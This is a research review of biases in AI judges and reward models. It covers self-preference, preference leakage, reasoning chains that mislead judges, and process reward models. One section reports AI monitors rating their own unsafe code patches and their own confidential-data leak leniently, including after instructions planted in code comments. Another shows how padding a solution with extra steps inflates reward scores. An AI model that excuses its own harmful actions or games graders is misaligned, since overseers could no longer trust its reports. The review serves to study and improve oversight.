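The DBG score can also count incompetence as bias, the weakness that Roytburg and colleagues' control addresses. A judge that chooses at random votes for itself half the time, so if its answers deserve to win only 5% of the time, its DBG score will be 45 points. This could explain why Chen and colleagues found the highest scores in the smallest models, including 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B against the far larger Llama-3.1-70B, while studies with answer keys found the most persistent self-preference in some of the largest.

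To test the effect of style, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel. In the attractive style, the DBG scores of two base models, which had not been trained as assistants, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. In the humorous style, the scores of the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points for the 7B model and from 2.0 to 1.2 for the 72B model.

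Self-preference therefore shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that judges respond to both style and content. However, a capable model may improve a weak answer while rewriting it. If DeepSeek-V3 did this to Llama-3.1-8B's answers, they would deserve to win more often, and the DBG score would fall even if the judge's bias had not changed. The check on content, a plot of embeddings of one model's original and rewritten answers, could easily miss such improvements.

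### Style passed from teacher to student

A judge can also find its own style in another model's work. Many developers train a model on answers written by a stronger one, and the trained model picks up some of the stronger model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own answers.

1. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
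2. The researchers trained separate copies of a base model on each set of answers. They did this with Mistral-7B and again with Qwen2.5-14B.
3. The students answered new questions, and the teachers judged them in pairs.

The researchers then compared each student's win rate before its own teacher with its win rate before the other student's teacher. Let $w_{AA}$ be the win rate that teacher $A$ gives its own student, and $\bar{w}_A$ the average of the win rates that the two teachers give that student. The preference leakage score is

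$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA} - \bar{w}_A}{\bar{w}_A} + \frac{w_{BB} - \bar{w}_B}{\bar{w}_B}\right).$$

If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the votes, each student averages 50%, and the score is 20%. If both teachers give student $A$ 60%, the score is 0. A shared preference, such as a liking for long answers, therefore cancels out, and so does any real difference in quality that both teachers notice.

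Averaged over two sets of questions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). Teaching a student is evidently not enough to make a judge favour it. The two teachers must also have different preferences, and GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar ones or produced students that were too alike.

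The effect was weaker when the judges were less closely related to the teachers. When GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro, close relatives of the two teachers, judged the answers, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With the more distant GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro, it was 2.8%. The effect also depended on how the student learned. Students that learned from the teachers' preferences between answers, instead of copying whole answers, had a score of 5.2%. Showing the student a few of the teacher's answers in its prompt, with no training, produced no leakage.

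When asked, the teachers could not reliably identify their students' work. Their accuracy was 30% to 53%, about the same as guessing or worse. But a small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students therefore had distinctive habits, and the teachers rewarded those habits without being able to say whose they were. A model might still use information about authorship that it cannot report when asked, but these results make it less plausible that the teachers knowingly favored related models.

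To find out which habits mattered, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time.

| Leakage score | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

"Style" here means features such as tone and sentence rhythm. For GPT and Gemini, removing any one of the three reduced the effect by between a third and a half. This is good evidence that inherited style can sway a judge reading another model's work. It does not show that style is enough on its own, because students also copy content from their teachers, including opinions and decisions about what to mention. The leakage was smallest for mathematics, where content is most constrained, and larger for writing and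 programming.

Paraphrasing did not reduce the bias in a more realistic test. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers that people had already compared. One answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4's errors favoured that model by 17.8 points, and by 18.7 points after paraphrasing. Correcting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

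Chen and colleagues addressed the same problem by giving two models the same training. When they trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one set of dialogues, the models' DBG scores against each other were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that their developers had trained separately. Shared training makes models write more alike, so style gives a judge less basis for favoring its own answers. It may also lead the models to make the same errors, which a DBG score can't detect when both answers contain them.

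### Steering the judge

Most research on biased judges changes the input and measures the effect on the score, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. Researchers can instead intervene inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text it reads as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

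Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, built such vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers made one kind of vector by subtracting the average activations in biased verdicts from those in unbiased ones, and another by using optimisation to search for a vector that made the desired verdict more likely. They also tried ordinary further training on examples of good and bad verdicts.

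The table shows how many verdicts each method reversed when the judge did not know who wrote the summaries. The last column applies these rates to an invented set of 100 verdicts. Before any intervention, 70 of these are right (40 for the judge's own summary and 30 for the rival's) and 30 are wrong, all for the judge's own summary.

| Method | Wrong self-votes reversed | Right self-votes reversed | Right votes for the rival reversed | Right verdicts afterwards, out of 100 |
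|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% | 57 |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% | 65 |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% | 78 |

The 97% is the paper's headline result, but the averaged vector also overturned most of the judge's justified votes for its own summaries. It seems to have made the judge vote for the other summary, largely regardless of which was better. In the example, both vectors make the judge less accurate, while further training makes it more accurate despite correcting only half as many biased votes. Reminding the judge of its bias in the prompt corrected none of the biased votes.

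Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that unjustified self-preference may have a simple representation inside the model, and that justified self-preference may have a different or more complicated one. The vector may instead encode a rule such as "choose the other one". The experiment covers one small model and one task, and it doesn't separate style from content, because both differ between the two summaries.

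### A taste for lists and bold text

A judge that prefers its own style might like that style in anyone's writing, and every other judge might like it too. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading preference models (which score answers during training) all strongly favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. Models can exploit this preference to climb public rankings.

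*Judging the Judges* (2026) measures the effect with pairs of answers that should tie, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. The bias score is the share of votes for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. Across five judges, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. If the judges never declared a tie, 88–96% of their votes went to the formatted version. The formatted answer always came first, but the judges' general bias towards the first answer was far too small to explain these scores.

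Such a large shared preference can easily be mistaken for self-preference, as in the earlier example of a judge that always picks the answer with more bullet points. The rewriting experiments in *Beyond the Surface* have the same ambiguity, because putting both answers into one style removes the effect of preferring good formatting along with the effect of any preference for the judge's own style.

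Comparing judges that write in different styles can separate a shared taste from a preference for one's own style. Researchers can show the same solution as a list and as prose to two judges, one that usually writes lists and one that usually writes prose. If both choose the list, they share a taste, but if each chooses its usual form, they prefer their own styles. The preference leakage score uses this principle, so it is the best evidence here that judges have individual tastes as well as shared ones. For GPT-4o and Llama, though, the score showed almost no individual tastes beyond the shared ones.

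Newer judges are not clearly less prone to these general biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave judges twelve bias tests and counted how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would produce. The average across the tests was 14.0 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o, and 9.7 for the median of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5.

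## What the judge believes about who wrote the work

A judge may respond to the wording of a solution or to what it believes about the author. Rewording experiments can't fully separate these, because new wording can also hide who wrote the text. Other experiments keep the wording fixed and change only the stated or implied author. Suppose a model accepts the solution that gives 53 when it appears as the model's own work, but rejects it when a user submits it. The style and the mistake are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

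### When the work is in the judge's own turn

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. If a coding agent writes a patch (a proposed change to a program) and the user then asks whether it is safe, the patch is in the agent's own earlier turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes models more lenient. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate the correctness or risk of code patches and computer actions, such as forwarding an email, in three formats:

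- **User's turn:** the work appears in a new conversation, in the user's message, with no stated author.
- **Previous turn:** the work appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

To test ratings of correctness, the researchers used patches for real software problems and ran each project's tests to find out which patches worked. They then calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

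GPT-5 rated its own patches with an AUROC of 0.99 when they appeared in the user's turn, 0.92 in its own previous turn, and 0.89 in the same turn as the rating. This means it misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of working and failing patches when they seemed to come from a user, and 8 to 11 in 100 when they seemed to be its own. In the latter case, its ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. If all the ratings had risen equally, the AUROC would have stayed the same, and a stricter threshold for approval would have solved the problem.

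The effect on unsafe code was larger. The researchers planted requests for something dangerous, such as an insecure way of running commands, in the code and disguised them as comments from its maintainers. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that they had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large shifts towards leniency were five to ten times as common as large shifts towards severity.

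Just stating who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. When the patch stayed in the user's turn and the prompt named the judge or another model as its author, a model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce its bias.

Style can't be the direct cause, because the patch is the same in every format. Shared errors can't explain the fall in AUROC either, because GPT-5 separated its own good and bad patches almost perfectly when they seemed to come from a user. But a follow-up question might raise ratings no matter who wrote the patch. To check this, Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches in the same formats. Most of the inflation disappeared in the coding tests. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on GPT-5's patches was 0.99 even when they appeared in Claude's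 own turn.

Khullar and colleagues take the stronger effect on a model's own output as a sign that models recognise their work in some way. If so, style could still matter indirectly, by making it believable that the model wrote the patch. The model may instead still hold the beliefs that led it to write the patch, and a question in the same conversation may encourage it to be consistent. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, developers who test a monitor on a fixed set of other models' patches could miss the problem completely.

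The results are less clear outside coding. Ratings also shifted in computer-use scenarios that the judges had not produced, so a judge doesn't always need to have produced the work for its ratings to shift. The paper is inconsistent about essays by other authors. According to its text, most shifts favoured the judge, but in its table seven of the ten models shifted in the self-critical direction. The tasks were short and simple, and a baseline AUROC of 0.99 suggests that most of the failing patches were easy to spot. The loss might be different for subtle errors.

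Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related effect with errors that the model had not made. He put the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, in either the user's message or the model's own reply, then let the model continue. Across 14 open models that don't write long chains of thought, the share of right final answers was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's reply. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from 28% in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct it.

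Moving the work into the user's turn is therefore an easy but limited improvement. Tsui took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They probably lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest, wherever those errors appeared.

An experiment at Google DeepMind found that a model is more likely to keep its earlier answer when it can see that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and was then allowed to reconsider. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when it could not. The visible answer was the model's own, so this comparison can't show whether another model's answer would have had the same effect.

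### "Your own" and "another model's"

Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship matters little, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that it has a consistent effect. To remove differences in wording, the study had ten models pick sentences from a fixed list instead of writing text. Each model repeatedly chose 20 of the list's 200 sentences, which described story events, characters, settings or styles. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

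Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But the preference disappeared after the researchers left out two judges whose scores hardly varied (at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion fell on two neighbouring scores) and adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. With all ten judges included, the basic adjustment left a preference of 0.18 points, but a version that let the preference vary between judges found no significant overall effect, though the judges differed considerably from one another.

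The researchers then paired each judge's own selections with selections by another model that the judge had rated almost equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

| Average score | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
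| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points. The real author made almost no difference, partly because the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge already rated equally, but that choice doesn't explain the label's effect. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the other label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both.

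The two studies' results are closer than they appear. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of the range of Khullar and colleagues' scale. Both studies suggest that a stated label has a modest effect, which is easier to detect when the judge has no objective standard to apply. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so the judges were not simply more generous to work they believed was theirs.

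Some recent models may be less affected. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 changed their ratings of a transcript by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written it. The older Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism.

A label can also make a model trust its own work less. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of one model answer a question, read another copy's answer and then answer again. Copies of the same model should be equally accurate on average, so when two disagree, an unbiased model should switch to the other answer about as often as it keeps its own. When labels showed which answer was its own and which was a peer's, Qwen2.5-32B switched far more often than it kept its answer. On factual questions, the difference between the two rates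 was 0.608 with the labels and 0.024 without them. Most of the models tested favoured the peer's answer, perhaps because an exchange of answers invites revision and a request for a rating does not.

### Experts, people and machines

Labels can also affect a judgment by suggesting how reliable the author is. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. They labeled each text with a source, such as "written by a human expert in the field", then swapped the labels within each pair. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when it was labeled as an expert's and the second as coming from an unknown source, but 44% of the time when the labels were swapped.

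The judges favoured experts over other people, people over language models, and language models over unknown sources. The evidence for some steps in this ranking is weak. The researchers tested the expert label only with GPT-4o, and only against an unknown source, so they inferred from the size of the effect that it ranks above the human label. Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 verdicts in 100. The preference for people over models was clearer for stories, at 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini.

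The judges never mentioned the labels in their written reasons, citing clarity, completeness and other qualities of the text instead. The prompt required the verdict before the reason, so the reason may have been a justification after the fact. Asking such a judge to explain its verdict won't reveal whether a label influenced it.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) shows how an authorship label can change the standard judges apply as well as their verdict. Judges compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Thirteen models chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped, a shift of 34.3 points. The shift for 556 human participants was 13.7 points.

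One exercise required a passage without the letter "e". Queneau's passage, in translation, obeyed the rule, and GPT-4's broke it nine times. The models still chose GPT-4's passage 63.9% of the time when it was labelled as human, compared with 28.9% when it was labelled correctly. One judge praised it for leaving out the letter. In a larger comparison with 14 models, judges who discussed a formal rule under both sets of labels changed their view of which text the rule favoured in 30% of cases. An objective standard evidently doesn't stop labels from swaying judges who fail to apply it.

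Arguments with an obvious flaw may be different. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed news comments to 505 people and to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. People rated the logic of the fallacious comments about 3.4 out of 5 when the label credited a person, with or without AI help, and 2.4 to 2.6 with other labels or no label. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), prestigious author names affected neither the scores that two models gave scientific papers nor the errors the models found.

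These two null results are closer to checking reasoning than the literary comparisons are. But they concern labels such as "AI" or a university's name, and don't show how a model judges work that appears in its own earlier turn.

### Reputations among models

The phrase "another language model" avoids a complication that real names introduce. A judge's training data may include a great deal about Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT, so seeing one of those names may bring that model's reputation into the judgment. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had these three models write short blog posts and choose the best one for each title. Gemini chose its own post 45.3% of the time without labels but only 11.3% of the time with correct labels, so it seems to have favored its own writing less when its name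 was attached. When the researchers put Claude's name on ChatGPT's posts, Gemini gave those posts 60.7% of its votes. The experiment used only ten titles, but the labels changed Gemini's choices by a large amount.

Names mattered much less in a test on code. *The Quiet Bundling* had two coding agents, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, grade 25 Python snippets randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. It found no meaningful evidence that either agent favoured its own company's name, though a small preference could have gone unnoticed with so few snippets.

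Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, measured the effects of labels and content separately in three newer models. To test labels, he put different names in the filenames of four documents that he had written himself. None of the judges changed its average score by more than 0.1 points out of 10 when the filename named its own family instead of a rival. But Sonnet 5.5's scores for individual documents changed much more. It scored one document 0.56 points lower and another 0.75 points higher when the filename named its own family.

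He then had the three models write 90 texts and score all of them under eight labels. The first column below shows how much higher a judge scored unlabelled texts from its own family, after accounting for how harshly that judge generally scores and how good the writer's texts generally are. The other columns show how changing the name on the label affected the scores.

| Judge | Own family's text, unlabelled | Own family's name instead of a rival's, on own text | Any model's name instead of a person's |
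|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon both favoured their own family's writing, but gave texts lower scores when the filename credited a model instead of a person. These two effects are compatible. A judge may like a text because it is familiar or because the judge agrees with it, while the judge's response to the name depends on what it has learned about that kind of author. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned people's low opinion of machine writing during training.

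The two effects can also cancel out. In the larger literary comparison, the judges chose the AI-written version over Queneau's 54.5% of the time without labels, but only 39.9% with correct labels. If the labels had lowered that share by about a third as much, the judges would have chosen each version half the time, and a test using only correct labels would have shown no bias. Testing each text with no label, a true label and a false one avoids this mistake.

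## Judging full chains of thought

Most of the judges described so far read a finished answer, sometimes with a short explanation. A judge that also reads the solver's chain of thought can see which method the solver chose, where it hesitated and how it writes. This extra text may help the judge find a mistake, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Adding the chain to the answer

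In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges the same answers with and without the reasoning chains that led to them. Three sizes of Qwen3 and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains and answers. The questions came from two factual datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts), and two math datasets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder MATH500.

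Ten models served as judges. The researchers classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong judges because of their size and accuracy on factual questions, and seven smaller Qwen, Llama and GLM models as weak. Each judge had to respond without reasoning first, replying "certain" if it was sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

The table gives false acceptance rates on Natural Questions. The paper reports wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers, so each rate here is the paper's figure divided by the share of answers that were wrong.

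| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With Qwen3-8B's chains | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With DeepSeek-V3.1's chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 30% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

After reading Qwen3-8B's chains, the weak judges accepted many more wrong answers, while the strong judges accepted fewer or about as many as before. The Qwen3-8B judge switched from rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it for 34.0% of all the answers, compared with 0.6% for Claude. But DeepSeek-V3.1's chains misled every judge. Tu and colleagues suggest that these chains look plausible and well structured even when they lead to a wrong answer.

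The strong judges' success with Qwen3-8B's chains is less impressive than it looks, because only 23.2% of the model's answers were right, and a judge that rejects more answers does well when most are wrong. Claude also accepted fewer right answers after reading the chains, 56% instead of 91%, yet its share of correct verdicts rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. If half the answers had been right, the same acceptance rates would have lowered Claude's accuracy from 81% to 74%.

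The prompt may have contributed to this strictness. In one chain about when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B mentions the correct year, 1957, before settling on 1958. A judge that reads such doubts has a good reason to reply "uncertain", even if it doesn't know which year is right.

On easy mathematics, by contrast, a judge that accepts everything looks accurate, because nearly all the answers are right (94% of Qwen3-8B's answers on GSM8K). When the Qwen3-8B judge saw the chains, it accepted 99% of the GSM8K answers, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. On 140 answers to MATH500 problems, half of them wrong, the chains raised its false acceptance rate from 53% to 84% and lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 83% of these wrong answers even without the chains, so a judge that is strong on facts may be weak on mathematics.

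The judges showed little sign of special trust in their own chains. DeepSeek-V3.1's chains raised its own false acceptance rate by 76 points, but they also raised the other five judges' rates by 51 to 70 points. Among the weak judges of Qwen3-8B's answers, GLM-4-Z1-32B had the largest increase (38 points), although it belongs to another model family. When Qwen3-8B answered a question and rated its answer in a single reply, it accepted 49% of its wrong answers, the same as when a separate copy read the answer and chain. Khullar and colleagues found that models were more lenient towards work that appeared in their own turn, but they tested stronger models on different tasks.

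### What in the chain matters

Tu and colleagues tested which features of a chain affect judges by adding irrelevant sentences to Qwen3-8B's chains on Natural Questions. They first added four true statements to disrupt fluency, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made these statements false to reduce factual accuracy, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the share of all answers, right or wrong, that each judge accepted.

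| Judge | No chain | Original chain | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | False statements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
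| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

True but irrelevant statements at the start of the chain were enough to cancel its whole effect on Qwen3-8B. False statements usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more of them had no consistent effect. GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of answers when one statement was false and 23.4% in the condition with the most false statements.

Tu and colleagues conclude that judges respond to both fluency and factual accuracy, but the inserted sentences are fluent and irrelevant. A solver that starts answering a question about Toyota by discussing the human skeleton may well be malfunctioning. The results also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether the judges became better at finding mistakes or just more suspicious.

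### Scoring one step at a time

A process reward model, or PRM, is a judge trained to score each step of a solution. For a question $q$ and steps $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the score for step $i$ is

$$r_i = \mathrm{PRM}(q, s_1, \dots, s_i).$$

Developers use these scores to choose between solutions, guide a solver while it writes, and reward it during training. Some PRMs learn from steps that people have marked as right or wrong. Others, such as Math-Shepherd, learn from automatic estimates of how likely a step is to lead to the correct final answer.

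Suppose a PRM scores each step of the solution that ends in 53. It gives 0.9 to the count of multiples of 3, 0.9 to the count of multiples of 5, 0.2 to the step that adds them without removing the overlap, and 0.8 to the re-check of the addition. The solution's overall score is 0.7 if the developer uses the mean, 0.8 if they use the last score and 0.2 if they use the lowest.

With the mean, extra steps can hide a bad one. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, show that adding $m$ steps to a solution of $k$ steps changes the mean by

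$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar{r}_{\text{new}} - \bar{r}\right),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the original steps and $\bar{r}_{\text{new}}$ that of the new ones. Four restatements that each score 0.9 would raise the example's mean from 0.7 to 0.8, although the answer would still be 53.

### Patterns that PRMs find harder

In *Socratic-PRMBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether PRMs find errors equally well in six patterns of reasoning: restating the problem, decomposing it into parts, gathering relevant facts, deducing, verifying, and integrating earlier conclusions. They used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions to math problems, producing 2,995 flawed chains. The benchmark's score ranges from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to identifying correct steps and wrong ones.

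The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 68.0 overall, with almost 80 on integration but less than 60 on decomposition. General models prompted to look for errors scored higher overall, from 70.8 for GPT-4o to 75.7 for o3-mini, but most also scored lower on decomposition than on integration. Li and colleagues suggest that the PRMs' training data contained too few examples of the rarer patterns.

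The position of the errors could also explain the result. The first error came at step 3.0 on average in the decomposition chains and at step 7.2 in the integration chains, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B tended to flag errors too late. The decomposition chains also contained more wrong steps, with an average of 3.3 compared with 2.0 in the integration chains.

PRMs also vary widely in how lenient they are. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B recognised 90.8% of correct steps but only 42.9% of wrong ones, whereas Skywork-PRM-7B recognised 22.7% of correct steps and 93.0% of wrong ones. Such large differences could easily hide a preference for a particular solver. The benchmark couldn't reveal such a preference anyway, because a single model, trained from Qwen2.5-72B, wrote all the original solutions.

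Shihab and colleagues tested features closer to reasoning style as defined here. They edited 4,687 chains by Llama-3-70B, many containing deliberate errors, by adding redundant steps, reordering steps that didn't depend on one another, or inserting confident phrases such as "clearly". None of these changes should affect whether a solution is correct. The table shows the original correlation between each model's scores and correctness, and how much each change reduced it.

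| Scorer | Original correlation | Loss from redundant steps | Loss from reordering | Loss from confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted to judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

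A fifth PRM, which is not in the table, had a correlation of only 0.100 to begin with. The other four clearly responded to the order and repetition of steps, but not all to the same degree. Some of the loss from reordering may have been justified, because reordering made some chains invalid. When people checked a sample of 500 edited chains, they found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid. The researchers removed the invalid chains they found, but similar ones may remain among the unchecked chains.

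Rewording affects scores less. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rephrase solutions or change their wordiness without changing the reasoning. For the vast majority of solutions, the scores from a Skywork PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM moved by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shihab and colleagues found that redundant steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% for 47.6% of chains, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The 10% is a relative increase, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.34 would count. The studies also edited the chains differently, and Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution with the Qwen model by its lowest step score, which is harder to raise by adding good steps.

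A PRM can be insensitive to wording and still not check the logic. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, the Skywork PRM's score typically fell by about 0.8, but the Qwen PRM's hardly changed. The Qwen PRM was better at detecting some false assumptions inserted into the reasoning, though it missed many others.

### Solvers that a PRM has not seen

A process reward model (PRM) is trained on solutions from particular models, and other models may write theirs differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two difficulties for a PRM. The questions may be harder or unfamiliar, and the steps may be unfamiliar because models of different types and sizes approach the same question differently.

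*PRM-BAS* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, compares two PRMs as guides for Qwen2-VL-7B. One was trained on that model's own solutions and the other on solutions by its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first gave significantly better results. A PRM trained on both models' solutions also improved solvers it had never seen, including InternVL models, whose style differs from Qwen's.

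This is compatible with the finding that verifiers do worse on solvers from their own family, although the two seem to conflict. A related verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the solver, whereas a PRM is trained on labelled examples of those mistakes. Knowing a solver's usual mistakes can help an overseer, provided the overseer doesn't make them too. The comparison doesn't show whether the PRM had learned the solver's style or its typical errors.

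*R-PRM* (2025) describes a process reward model (PRM) that writes an analysis of each step before scoring it. On problems unlike those in its training data, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, stayed above 60 out of 100, while most of the open PRMs in the comparison did poorly. This is evidence that the PRM can handle new questions, but not that it can judge reasoning from new solvers.

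### Hedges, confidence and displayed reflection

In a chain of thought, phrases such as "it is possible that" or "wait, let me check" may reflect real doubt or checking, or they may just be habits. A judge that responds to them could favour a solver that shares its habits.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite short factual answers so that wrong ones sounded definite and right ones hesitant. Three judges then chose between them. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 92.4% and Gemma 4 26B 92.8%. When the wrong answers instead came with invented citations, accuracy fell to 78.8%, 71.2% and 51.0%. The study doesn't give the judges' accuracy on unedited pairs, so it's unclear how many errors each cue caused. But both tests drew on the same collection of questions, and the citations clearly misled the judges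 much more than the confident tone did. Confident phrases also had only a small effect on PRMs.

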